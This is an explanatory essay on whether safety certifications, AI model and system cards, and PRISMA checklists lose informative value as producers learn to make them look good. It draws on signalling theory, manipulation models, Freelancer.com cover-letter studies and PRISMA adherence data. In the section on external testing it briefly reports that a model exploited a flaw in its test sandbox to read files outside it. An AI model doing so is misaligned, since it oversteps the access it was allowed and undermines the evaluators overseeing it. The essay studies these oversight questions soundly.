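# Do safety certifications and AI model cards lose their signal as developers learn to produce them?

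## What are these documents, and what would it mean for them to lose signal?

Safety certifications, reporting checklists and AI model cards are documents that producers use to show outsiders how carefully they work. Outsiders need them because they can seldom watch the work. A hospital can't observe the literature search behind a review of drug trials, and a company that buys access to an AI model can't see how the developer tested it. The documents help only as long as careful producers are more likely than careless ones to have them. That can change once everybody knows what a good document looks like, because careless producers may then write good-looking ones too.

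AI developers adopted this practice recently. Medical researchers, psychologists and manufacturers have done it for longer, so their experience is a natural guide to what happens next.

### The documents

A systematic review collects and combines the existing studies on one question, such as whether a drug works. PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses) is a checklist for writing one up. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) sets out the current version, whose 27 items include the full search strategy for every database and the authors' competing interests. The review's authors fill in the checklist themselves, noting where in the manuscript each item appears. Page and colleagues urge journal editors to have submissions checked against it, and they expect guideline developers, policy makers, healthcare providers and patients to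 benefit. They also warn against using PRISMA to judge a review's conduct or methodological quality. Authors can complete every item by accurately describing a poor search, so a completed checklist doesn't prove that a review is sound.

Preregistration means depositing a study's design and analysis plan in a public registry, where it is time-stamped and can't be edited, so that readers can tell planned analyses from ones the researchers thought of later. Some journals mark such articles with a badge. Under the rules in the Association for Psychological Science's *Open Practice Badges*, which three of its journals adopted from 2014, authors also had to report their results according to the plan, and the journal noted any well-justified changes. The association relied largely on authors' public statements that they had met the criteria, which it called the disclosure method, though an editor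 could refuse a badge over unreported registrations or analyses. Readers could compare the plan with the article themselves, but this took time.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards for how organisations manage themselves, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental impact. A certificate attests that a firm's management system meets the requirements, not that its products are good. ISO explains that it doesn't issue certificates itself; external certification bodies do, and the firm chooses which one to use. Accreditation bodies vouch for the competence of certifiers, but a certifier can operate without accreditation. Customers are the main audience for certificates, and in some industries a law or contract requires them. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 and 676,232 for ISO 14001. AI developers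 have begun to obtain certificates too. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, announced that the accredited certifier Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for managing AI. Anthropic called the certificate "independent validation" of its approach to risk.

Model cards began mainly as a fairness tool. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine learning model attach one or two pages on its intended uses, test data, limits, and results broken down by groups such as age and sex. It included a sample card for a smile detector. When the detector classified an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Developers write the cards themselves, and the proposal didn't assign anyone to check them. Mitchell and colleagues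 acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and doubted that standardisation could rule out misleading cards any time soon. They hoped the cards would be widely read, including by policymakers and the people a model affects. Google's *Model Cards* now describes them as technical artifacts for developers, with some use for everyone else.

System cards are longer than model cards. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) used the term for an account of a whole system, often several models working together. Among large developers it now usually means the safety report that accompanies a major release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers biological and cyber capabilities, safeguards against misuse, and the model's own tendency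 to misbehave, among other topics. Usage is loose, and a commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, calls it a "200+ page model card". The developer runs most of the tests, writes the text and corrects it. OpenAI records in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it revised some health results 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Business customers and regulators can use these cards, and a few outside commentators go through them line by line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, works through a later Anthropic card section by section, looking for what is new.

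System cards often include a statement about external testing. Anthropic states in its September card that it ran most evaluations in-house but also engaged outsiders to test versions of the model with and without harmlessness training, and that their input contributed to the launch decision. Some of their findings are specific; for example, one testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, to read files outside it. But the developer engages the testers and writes the account of their work, so a reader without the testers' own report depends on the developer's summary.

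Frontier safety frameworks are developers' published rules for testing their strongest models and responding if those models prove dangerous. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commits to test its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which triggered safeguards even for internal use. The public and governments rely on these frameworks as evidence of what a company will do under pressure, yet the company writes the rules, applies them to its own models and can amend them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the policy, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes. Regulators have started to add outside obligations,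 and Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for the rules in California and the European Union.

### Signal, with numbers

A document's signal is what a reader can learn from it about the producer's real safety or quality, beyond what the reader already knew. For example, suppose that 50 of 100 AI developers are careful and 50 are careless, and an outsider can't tell which is which. Before reading any documents, the outsider should give each developer a 50% chance of being careful.

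At first, 80% of the careful developers (40) and 20% of the careless ones (10) publish a model card. Of the 50 developers with a card, 40 are careful, so seeing a card should raise the outsider's estimate that a developer is careful from 50% to 80%.

Some years later, 95% of the careful developers and 85% of the careless ones publish. On average that is 47.5 careful publishers and 42.5 careless ones, so about 53% of the 90 publishers are careful. The card has gone from strong evidence of care to almost none, although no developer has become less careful and more developers than ever are publishing. This is signal erosion, a fall over time in how well a document separates careful producers from careless ones.

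An outsider who sees a card can update the odds that the developer is careful by multiplying them by the ratio between the two publication rates. That ratio falls from 4 (80 to 20) to about 1.1 (95 to 85). At a ratio of exactly 1, seeing a card would not change the odds.

The absence of a card, by contrast, remains nearly as bad a sign as it was at first. Of the 50 developers who don't publish at the start, 10 are careful, or 20%. Later it is 2.5 out of 10, or 25%. But the sign now applies to only 10 developers instead of 50. An outsider who trusts every publisher and distrusts everyone else would judge 80 of the 100 developers correctly at the start and 55 later, when tossing a coin would get 50.

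The example considers only whether a developer has a card, but the same arithmetic works for any feature of the card that a reader can observe, such as a test result from a named outsider or an admission that the new model does worse than the last one. Readers could therefore stop learning much from the existence of a card while still learning from particular items in it.

### Imitation, improvement and silence

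A document could seem less useful for several reasons. Careless developers might copy careful ones. Developers might also improve until few careless ones remain, which would be a success. Or they might publish less. The table shows each case separately by changing the numbers in the example.

| Case | Careful developers, of 100 | Careful ones who publish | Careless ones who publish | Chance of being careful, with a card | Chance of being careful, without one |
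|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Careless developers imitate | 50 | 95% | 85% | 53% | 25% |
| Most developers become careful | 90 | 80% | 20% | 97% | 69% |
| Fewer developers publish | 50 | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |

When most developers become careful, a card raises the outsider's estimate that its developer is careful from 90% to 97%, a gain of 7 points where it used to be 30. Careful developers are still four times as likely as careless ones to publish a card, so cards separate the two groups as well as before. The gain is smaller because there is less left to find out. Anyone who tracked only the size of the gain would wrongly conclude that cards were failing. If every developer became careful, cards would no longer distinguish between developers, but that wouldn't be a problem because there would be no careless ones to identify.

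When fewer developers publish, a card is as informative as it was at the start. But only 25 developers have one, and the outsider learns less about the other 75, because they now include many careful developers.

Developers can also keep publishing these documents but put less in them. NTIA gives the example of Meta, whose model card for its LLaMA language model broke down the training data by source, with 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code-hosting site GitHub. For LLaMA 2, Meta disclosed only that it used a new mix of publicly available data that excluded data from its own products. Outsiders had less information, but this doesn't show that Meta had become less careful or that careless developers had caught up. NTIA complained that such differences make it hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns", that is, to tell whether a developer chose to hide missing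 information or never found it out.

Gaps in model cards don't establish a decline either. *MetaGAI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for software that writes model cards automatically, cites an earlier analysis of many cards in which evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete. That analysis describes the cards at one time, so showing that disclosure is shrinking would require comparing cards across several years.

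### The production effect

A document can do some good even if nobody reads it. Somebody has to run the tests and answer the questions to fill it in, and may fix problems along the way. Any resulting improvement in the producer's own work is the production effect.

Mitchell and colleagues intended from the start that model cards would improve how models are developed. Their second sample card covered a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. The first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the team later reduced the problem. They suggested that teams might find such biases earlier if they made a card for every launch. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) likewise describes model cards as a way to encourage more responsible practice during development. Page and colleagues similarly recommend knowing the PRISMA items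 while planning a review, well before writing it up.

These are hopes, and a producer can defeat them by filling in the form and carrying on as before. Whether a document has a production effect is separate from whether it carries signal. If writing a card makes developers catch faults, it might be worth requiring from every developer even if readers can't tell from the cards who is careful. Conversely, a badge might identify the careful researchers perfectly without having changed what any of them did.

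The two aims can even conflict. The Center for Open Science's *Badges for Open Research Practices Available on OSF Registrations* describes badges both as a reward that signals open practices and as "a norming activity" that moves whole research communities towards them. If the norming succeeds completely, everyone has the badge, and it no longer singles anyone out.

Imitation can turn into improvement in the same way. A careless developer that wants a convincing card may have to run some real tests to fill it, and may act on the results. We need data to tell how often this happens and how often the developer just picks tests it expects to pass.

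### What data would tell these cases apart

To tell whether the documents have lost signal, researchers would need a measure of carefulness that doesn't come from the documents, such as serious incidents per model or results from outsiders who test everyone's models in the same way. Counting documents isn't enough, because publication rises under imitation, as in the example, but could also rise because developers had reformed. Researchers would need the outside measure for developers with and without cards, at two or more dates. If imitation is the cause, the gap in outside results between publishers and non-publishers narrows while the field as a whole gets no better, whereas if developers have improved, outside results improve across the field. To detect shrinking disclosure, researchers would also have to score the cards' contents against the same list of items each year.

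The developers' own scores are a poor substitute. OpenAI warns that results from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with those in the Astra card, because policies, graders and datasets change. It has also dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions because recent models scored too close to the maximum to tell them apart. The company does rerun some current tests on earlier models, and those results can be compared fairly. But a rise in published scores from one card to the next doesn't by itself show that the newer model is safer, because the tests may have become easier.

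Measuring the production effect instead requires comparing the same producers before and after they start making the document. Volunteers are a bad sample because the developers who volunteer first may have been improving anyway. A rule gives much better evidence if it applies to some producers but not to similar ones, or if it takes effect for them at different dates.

The last difficulty is small sample size, which is a serious problem for AI because there are few frontier developers. With 10 careful and 10 careless developers, publication rates of 95% and 85% would differ by a single company, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. Systematic reviews, journal articles and certified firms are far more numerous, so researchers have some hope of detecting the same patterns there.

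## Why would a document tell readers less as its producers get better at making it?

The example above didn't explain why only 20% of the careless developers published a model card at first, even though a card made any developer look better. The usual explanation in economics is that a card cost them more than it cost the careful ones. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, developed this explanation for education. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be, but they can see how long the applicant studied. Spence argued that education separates good applicants from bad ones only if it costs the good ones less, counting time and mental strain as well as money. Otherwise all applicants face the same wages and the same costs, so they all make the same choice.

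His numerical example has two groups of applicants, worth 1 and 2 to an employer. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group ½, and doesn't make anyone better at the job. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. After studying that long, a less productive applicant ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and a more productive one with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Either would get 1 without studying. So only the more productive group studies, and the employer pays each applicant what they are worth. Any threshold between 1 and 2 gives the same result.

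Now suppose a cram course lowers the less productive group's cost to ½ as well. Everyone studies, and the employer can't use education to tell the groups apart. But if education instead becomes ten times cheaper for both groups, the employer can separate them again by requiring between 10 and 20 units. A document that has become easier to produce is therefore still a good signal if careful producers keep their advantage over others and readers can ask for more. Readers of a checklist can't always ask for more, because a checklist such as PRISMA has only 27 items for even the most careful team to complete.

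### A model with two kinds of producer skill

Applicants in this example differ only in productivity. In practice, a document can also look good because its producer is skilled at making documents. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) study a reader who sees one number and can't tell how much of it reflects quality and how much reflects this skill. Their examples are websites tuned for search engines, sellers who buy reviews, and students who train for a test, but the same algebra applies to safety documents.

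Let η (eta) be a producer's true quality and γ (gamma) its gaming ability. If nobody rewarded good documents, the document would show η exactly. But readers do reward them. Let β (beta) be the weight that readers put on the document, so that each extra point on it raises their estimate of quality by β points. The producer can add b points by dressing the document up, at a cost of b²/(2mγ), where m is how manipulable this kind of document is. The first points are cheap and later ones cost more and more. Since b points bring a gain of βb, the producer stops at b = mβγ. What the reader sees is

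x = η + mβγ

When m = 1 and β = 0.68, a developer with quality 1 and no gaming ability produces a document that scores 1. A developer with quality 0 and gaming ability 2 produces one that scores 1.36, so the reader ranks the lower-quality developer higher.

Documents become less informative when producers differ in their ability to game them. If every producer inflated its document by the same amount, the reader could subtract that amount and recover η exactly. For example, if all AI developers hired equally good editors, their system cards would become more polished without becoming less informative.

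To put numbers on the loss, let quality and gaming ability each have a variance of 1, with no correlation between them. The variance of x is then 1 from quality plus m²β² from gaming, and the share due to quality is

1 / (1 + m²β²)

With these variances, this share is also the best weight for a reader to put on the document, given how producers are behaving. But producers react to the weight. With m = 1, if the reader takes documents at face value (β = 1), producers inflate so much that the share due to quality is only 0.50. If the reader cuts the weight to 0.50, producers inflate less and the share rises to 0.80. Repeated adjustments settle at about 0.68, where the weight equals the share, which Frankel and Kartik call a fixed point. They calculate the weights for m = 1, and the other rows of the table follow from their formulas.

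| Manipulability (m) | Fixed-point weight, and share due to quality | Average squared error | Best weight to commit to | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

When producers learn to make better-looking documents, they in effect raise m. As m goes from 0.5 to 2, the share due to quality falls from 85% to 50%, even though nobody's true quality has changed. The document still helps readers who discount it. At m = 2, their average squared error is 0.5, compared with 1 if they ignored it. Readers who still take it at face value have an error of 4, so they would do better not to read it.

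Frankel and Kartik connect their model to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 warning that a statistical pattern is likely to break down once somebody uses it to control people's behaviour. In their model the pattern weakens but doesn't break down, because readers who trust the document less also give producers less reason to inflate it.

Higher stakes make a document less informative, just as easier manipulation does. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, found that as the incentive to look good grows, readers learn more about how well the producer can game the document and less about what the producer would have done without that incentive. They also found that showing the document to more readers can make it less informative for the existing ones. If that holds for system cards, a card written for customers could become less useful to them once a regulator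 starts relying on it.

The share also falls if producers become more alike in quality. Halving the standard deviation of quality lowers the share as much as doubling m does, so at m = 1 the share would drop from 68% to 50% with no change in gaming ability. But the reader's error would also drop, from 0.32 to about 0.13, as in the earlier case where most developers become careful.

### Trusting the document less than it deserves

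At the fixed point, the reader is making the best possible use of the documents that come in, but can still do better by committing in advance to a lower weight. At m = 2, the best such weight is about 0.42 instead of 0.50. Producers then inflate less, and the share due to quality rises from 50% to 59%, which cuts the average squared error by about 0.09. Underusing the documents adds back about 0.05, so the error falls from 0.50 to about 0.46. Some underweighting always helps in this model, because a small step below the fixed point adds almost no error from underuse, while the reduced gaming lowers the error immediately.

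The improvement is modest (about 8% at m = 2), and the commitment is hard to keep. Once the documents are in, the reader would prefer to use a weight of 0.59, and if producers expect the reader to switch to it, they will inflate after all. Underweighting also doesn't help a small reader, because producers won't change their behaviour for one customer, who then makes worse decisions. Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend it to readers with market power, such as a large search engine, or to a government that intervenes on everyone's behalf. For AI, these would be a regulator or a very large buyer. Frankel and Kartik also suggest discounting the most manipulable items most. A lender, for example, might put relatively more weight on the length of a borrower's credit history than on current credit use, if the history is harder to manipulate.

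### What the model leaves out

The most important assumption is that all effort spent on the document is gaming and none of it improves the product. This poorly describes a developer that runs real tests to fill in its system card and fixes what it finds. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), which is about disclosing how decision algorithms work, doesn't count people as gaming a rule if they respond by actually becoming more eligible. Frankel and Kartik acknowledge that their advice could reverse if the reader values the effort itself, as a school may want its students to study. A regulator who gave system cards less weight to make them more honest would also weaken the incentive to run the tests.

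Gaming ability might also be worth knowing about, because a developer that documents its work well may be better organised in general. In that case the reader should care about γ as well as η, and at m = 2 there is no longer a case for a lower weight once γ makes up half of what the reader wants to know.

The table's zero correlation is also a simplification. Frankel and Kartik think a negative correlation is plausible for sellers who buy reviews, since they may also cut corners on the product. They expect a positive correlation for students, because wealthier families can pay for both good schooling and test practice. Large AI developers could resemble the students, with money for both safety researchers and skilled writers. If so, gaming would do less damage than in the table, because developers with polished documents would also tend to be better.

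In the main model, the reader's estimate also rises in a straight line with the score, and scores have no maximum. When scores have a maximum, producers can bunch at the top, and the reader loses information even if the producers are all equally good at gaming. This is more likely with a checklist than with a 200-page report. *Suspicious Perfection* (2026) studies how ratings can even reach a point where a higher score is less credible and a perfect one looks suspicious.

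Finally, the producer makes only one document. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models a longer relationship, in which an investor watches a startup's performance reports and can pull out. A bad startup can pay to make its reports look like a good one's. If it cares enough about the future, it does this most when its reputation is at the point where the investor would leave, so impressive reports can appear just before a collapse. In the model, more precise reports can also leave the investor worse off, because a bad startup works harder at the imitation when it would otherwise be exposed quickly. Publishing a system card with every release therefore doesn't guarantee that readers will eventually find out which developers are careful.

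### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

No comparable experiment exists for safety documents. The closest natural experiment comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers bid with a price and a cover letter. On 19 April 2023, the site gave members on its higher-priced plans a button that wrote a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile. It hadn't announced the tool beforehand, and employers couldn't see who was using it.

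*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) analysed 5.8 million bids on about 114,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing, from January to September 2023. It measured tailoring by how closely the important words in each letter matched those in the job post. Before the tool arrived, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored had about a 17% better chance of winning the job.

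In a comparison of workers with and without access to the tool, before and after its launch, access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most. The tool therefore helped most where tailoring had been hardest, which is how Spence's condition fails.

Employers reacted within a month. The extra chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) for each unit of tailoring fell by about 52%. Cui and colleagues call this a fall in correlation, but it is a change in a regression coefficient. The link between tailoring and job offers vanished. The link between callbacks and workers' reputation scores, which the site calculates from past jobs and reviews, grew by 22%. So employers relied less on tailoring, which had become easy to fake, and more on reputation scores,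 which were still hard to fake, much as the theory predicts.

The link between tailoring and callbacks also weakened for workers who didn't use the tool, falling by 36%, compared with 70% for letters written with it. Some of these workers may have used ChatGPT, but employers may also have discounted all tailored letters because they couldn't reliably tell which ones had taken effort. Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they put on tailoring by about half, and newcomers cut it by a little over a quarter.

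The 52% figure is weaker evidence than the effect on tailoring. It compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no unaffected group of employers, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks earlier. Tailoring also had little influence on callbacks even before the tool, explaining less than 0.03% of their variation after controlling for the bid's other features.

Callbacks also show only what employers believed about the letters, and those beliefs could have been wrong. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines whether the letters had really become less informative, using coding jobs on the same site from 2021 to mid-2024. A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the worker had evidently read the job post. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher grades, and among those hired, workers with higher grades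 were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later data, the grades no longer predicted this. Among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer got lower grades. Only hired workers have star ratings, so the ratings can't show how the rejected ones would have done.

The proposals' grades became more spread out, with the standard deviation rising from about 3 points to 4.6. Employers could therefore still tell a better proposal from a worse one, but they could no longer learn much about the worker from the difference. This looks more like Frankel and Kartik's model, where gaming adds misleading variation, than like the cram course that leaves everyone identical.

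Galdin and Silbert simulated how losing this signal would affect hiring. They fitted a Spence-style model to data from before ChatGPT, then removed written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. The simulation assumes that proposals have become completely useless, and nobody has observed these changes on the site.

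The simulation's results look much worse than what Cui and colleagues observed. They found no visible change in how many jobs led to an interview, a hire or a completed project, and they suggest that reputation scores partly made up for the weaker letters. Both findings can be right, because the number of hires can hold steady while employers choose worse people. Even in the simulation, the hiring rate falls by only 1.5%. Galdin and Silbert also estimate that observable characteristics such as reputation explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. If that's correct, employers replaced a weakened signal with a poor one that also favours established workers over newcomers.

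### How far the comparison goes

Safety documents resemble this case most closely in their wording. Readers of a model card, like employers on Freelancer.com, can't see how much work went into the text, and software can now write model cards automatically. A fluent, thorough-sounding section on risks used to be some evidence that somebody had spent time thinking about them, and it's reasonable to expect that evidence to weaken in the same way.

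But cover letters are an extreme case. Workers typically wrote them in under two minutes, and Galdin and Silbert assume that the letters contained almost no information except through the effort they reflected. System cards also report facts, such as how often a model complied with dangerous requests. A developer can choose flattering tests or word the results generously, but using a language model to write the card doesn't make a false number true, and an outsider with access to the system could check it.

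AI developers are also few and well known, while the average job in Cui and colleagues' data attracted about 51 bids. Spence wrote explicitly about markets with many signallers who appear too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Frontier developers publish repeatedly under their own names, so they have more to lose if someone catches them exaggerating, though Ekmekci and colleagues' startup is a reason not to rely on this too much.

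A more worrying difference is that readers of system cards may get little feedback on whether their trust was justified. In Spence's account, employers hire people, find out how productive they are and correct their beliefs. On Freelancer.com, a job is finished within days and the employer leaves a rating. Someone who trusts a careless AI developer's system card may see nothing go wrong for years, and if something does go wrong, they may not be able to trace it to the testing. They also have no equivalent of Freelancer.com's reputation score. Without feedback, readers may go on trusting documents long after the documents stop being informative.

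### Decoupling

Sociologists have a reason to expect documents to become less informative as producers get better at making them. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many policies, departments and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them, whether or not they help with the work. Adopting them brings an organisation legitimacy and money and keeps it from looking negligent. One of their examples is the economic analysis that a firm commissions to reassure investors, even though "no one may read, understand, or believe" it.

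General rules often don't fit the details of the work. An organisation that enforced them strictly would get less done, and one that inspected itself closely would produce a record of its own failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations deal with this by decoupling, which means keeping the official structure for show while letting daily practice differ from it. Managers avoid close inspection, define goals vaguely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith. According to Meyer and Rowan, outsiders such as accreditors, trustees and government agencies also tend to accept credentials at face value, because that is more comfortable and predictable than checking.

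In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as auditing spread through British public life, auditors increasingly checked whether an organisation had a system for controlling its work, and looked less at the work itself. An organisation could then satisfy them by making itself easy to audit. Power also described the opposite danger, which he called colonisation, where staff do change their work, but to fit what auditors can check.

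Both the economic and the sociological accounts predict fuller documents without better work behind them, but they differ most sharply on how readers respond. In the economic account, readers notice that a document has become easy to produce and discount it, as the employers on Freelancer.com did. Meyer and Rowan would expect many institutional readers to keep accepting it, because those readers need to be able to say that they asked for it. In the earlier model, these readers stay at β = 1 while m rises, and they can end up worse informed than if they had read nothing. Readers in the economic account would also welcome an easy way to inspect the producer, whereas Meyer and Rowan predict that both readers and producers will try to avoid inspection.

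The accounts also differ on where to look for hollow documents. Economists would look for producers with high gaming ability, whereas Meyer and Rowan would look for fields where outsiders can't easily judge the output. They contrast cars, which customers and governments can examine one by one, with high school graduates. Freelance coding is closer to cars, since the employer soon finds out whether the website works. Decoupling should therefore be rare on Freelancer.com, so the results from that site are weak evidence against decoupling in AI safety, where the output is much harder to judge. Timing may matter too. *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of later research, describes how a practice becomes more entrenched as more organisations adopt it. Late adopters of ISO standards, for example, would then be under pressure to get a certificate whether or not they had any use for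 it.

Underweighting the document would work less well under the sociological account. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a producer inflates its document a little less when readers trust it a little less. But if producers need the document simply to be taken seriously, they will still need it when readers trust it a little less, so their behavior won't change.

An organisation whose practices are decoupled from its documents can still do good work. Meyer and Rowan thought that staff in such organisations often solve problems informally and that the good faith they display could be real. Whether a developer follows its published framework day to day therefore doesn't necessarily show how careful it is. To find out which account better fits AI safety documents, researchers would need to study the readers as well as the texts, including whether customers and regulators discount polished documents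 or ask to see the evidence behind them.

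## Does a completed PRISMA checklist still show that a review is sound?

A completed PRISMA checklist never proved that a review was sound, because PRISMA covers only what authors report. Readers could still hope to learn from the checklist whether the article describes its methods fully, and perhaps whether the team is careful, if careful teams are more likely to use PRISMA.

Page and Moher (2017), in *Evaluations of the uptake and impact of the Preferred Reporting Items*, trace PRISMA to QUOROM (Quality of Reporting of Meta-analyses), a checklist that 30 epidemiologists, statisticians, editors and other researchers produced in 1999. QUOROM covered meta-analyses that pool the numerical results of randomised trials. PRISMA replaced it in 2009, with 27 items. The 2020 revision also has 27 items, but some are harder to meet. For example, Page and colleagues expect the full search strategy for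 every database, whereas in 2009 the strategy for one database was enough.

Cynthia Mulrow examined 50 medical reviews from 1985 and 1986, and only one clearly specified how its authors had found, selected and appraised the studies.

### More reviews, and more reasons to publish them

Systematic reviews had multiplied by the time PRISMA was in wide use. *The Mass Production of Redundant, Misleading, and Conflicted Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* (2016), by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, reports that their annual output rose 2,728% between 1991 and 2014, compared with 153% for all articles in PubMed. It roughly estimates that about 3% of meta-analyses were both decent and clinically useful. Some of the rest fell short because they duplicated other reviews, a fault no reporting checklist could catch.

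Page, Shamseer and colleagues (2016), in *Epidemiology and Reporting Characteristics of Systematic Reviews of Biomedical Research*, used a stricter definition and read the full texts. They still estimated more than 8,000 new reviews a year, about three times as many as in 2004. The likely causes they list include promotion committees that count articles and cash bonuses for publishing. Such incentives raise the stakes, which makes a document less informative in Frankel and Kartik's model.

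### Reporting in 2004 and 2014

Unlike most research on PRISMA, the same study has a baseline. It compares 300 reviews that entered the MEDLINE database in November 2004, before PRISMA existed, with a random sample of 300 from February 2014. The clearest change was in the flow diagram, which shows how many studies the reviewers found and how many they discarded at each stage. The share of reviews with a complete diagram rose from 7% to 69%. The share that fully explained why studies were excluded rose from 48% to 70%.

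Other items barely moved, at least at first sight. The share of reviews with a search that someone else could rerun went from 42% to 45%. But the breakdown by type of review looks quite different. (Cochrane is an international organisation that produces reviews to its own strict standards. Assessing risk of bias means judging whether flaws in each included study may have distorted its result.)

| Type of review | Full search strategy, 2004 | 2014 | Risk of bias assessed, 2004 | 2014 |
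|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 78% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Other reviews of treatments | 18% | 34% | 49% | 74% |
| Epidemiology | 11% | 35% | 30% | 59% |
| Diagnosis and prognosis | 17% | 39% | 13% | 67% |
| Other topics | 28% | 34% | 42% | 38% |
| All | 42% | 45% | 67% | 70% |

Every type of review improved on the search strategy, by between 6 and 24 points, but the total in the bottom row rose by only 3 because the mix of reviews had changed. Cochrane reviews made up 125 of the 300 in 2004, partly because Cochrane then published in quarterly batches, and only 45 of the 300 in 2014. Reviews from outside Cochrane were better reported than before, but they also made up much more of the sample, so the total doesn't show most of the improvement.

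It is unclear how much of this improvement PRISMA caused, because over the same decade researchers also gained new tools for assessing bias and a journal devoted to systematic reviews. Gains within single fields were also uneven. In *Reporting Quality of Systematic Reviews/Meta-Analyses of Acupuncture*, the share of reviews that gave a rationale rose from 61% to 92% after 2009, while the share that stated their objectives fell from 99% to 85%. In periodontology, abstracts scored higher after a PRISMA checklist for abstracts came out in 2013, but *There is still room for improvement in the completeness of abstract reporting* attributes the gain largely to 2 of the checklist's 12 items.

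### The easy items and the hard ones

Page and Moher pooled 57 studies that had scored 6,487 reviews against the 2009 checklist. Among the 2,382 reviews published after PRISMA, 12 items each had a compliance rate above 80%. Most of these are simple, such as calling the article a systematic review in its title, giving a rationale, describing the included studies and stating conclusions. Nine others, including the search strategy, the risk of bias in individual studies and the source of funding, each had a rate below two thirds. Only 21% of reviews gave a protocol or registration number, the least common item.

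Page and Moher suggest several reasons why reviews miss some items. Some items have several parts, and authors may report only the first. Some journals had no room for a full search strategy. Readers learn least from the items that nearly everyone meets, because a careless team can write a rationale as easily as a careful one. They would learn more from a full search strategy or a proper account of bias.

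The pooled figures can't show a trend because most of the 57 studies combined reviews from before and after 2009, so Page and Moher couldn't formally compare the two periods. They found only eight studies of whether reviews are better reported in journals that endorse PRISMA. Six looked at journals that only recommend it in their instructions to authors, and two looked at journals that ask for a completed checklist. All eight were cross-sectional or uncontrolled before-and-after studies, and Page and Moher listed them without pooling their results. They were surprised that nobody had run a controlled study of whether PRISMA works, given what regulators require of a new drug.

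### Reviews that cite the 2020 version

If PRISMA use is still a sign of good reporting, reviews whose authors say they used it should be noticeably more complete than others. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) scored 67 non-Cochrane treatment reviews published since January 2022 whose authors said they had followed the 2020 version. On average, the reviews met 43% of the 42 items and sub-items, and none met them all. All but one described the included studies, but only 8 fully reported their search strategy and only 5 properly explained how they had judged the certainty of the evidence.

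The scoring was harsh. Authors got credit for an item only if they covered every essential element or, when the item didn't apply, said so. *Reporting quality of systematic reviews published from 2011 to 2024*, which covers 20 reviews in one Korean nursing journal, reports a mean score of 65% on the same checklist, with all 20 judged to have fully reported the search strategy. Such a wide gap on one item is probably due in large part to how the assessors marked it. Comparing averages from different studies is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether reporting has improved or worsened over time.

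Ivaldi and colleagues also had no comparison group, so their results show that PRISMA users report badly but not whether others report worse. *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* compares reviews in emergency medicine journals that used PRISMA 2020 with reviews that didn't. At least 80% of the reviews that used it met 18 of 41 items, against 14 for the rest. The difference was statistically significant on only one item, the methods for assessing reporting bias. But the study included just 31 users and 100 non-users, so it could easily have missed moderate differences, and some of the non-users may have followed the 2009 version.

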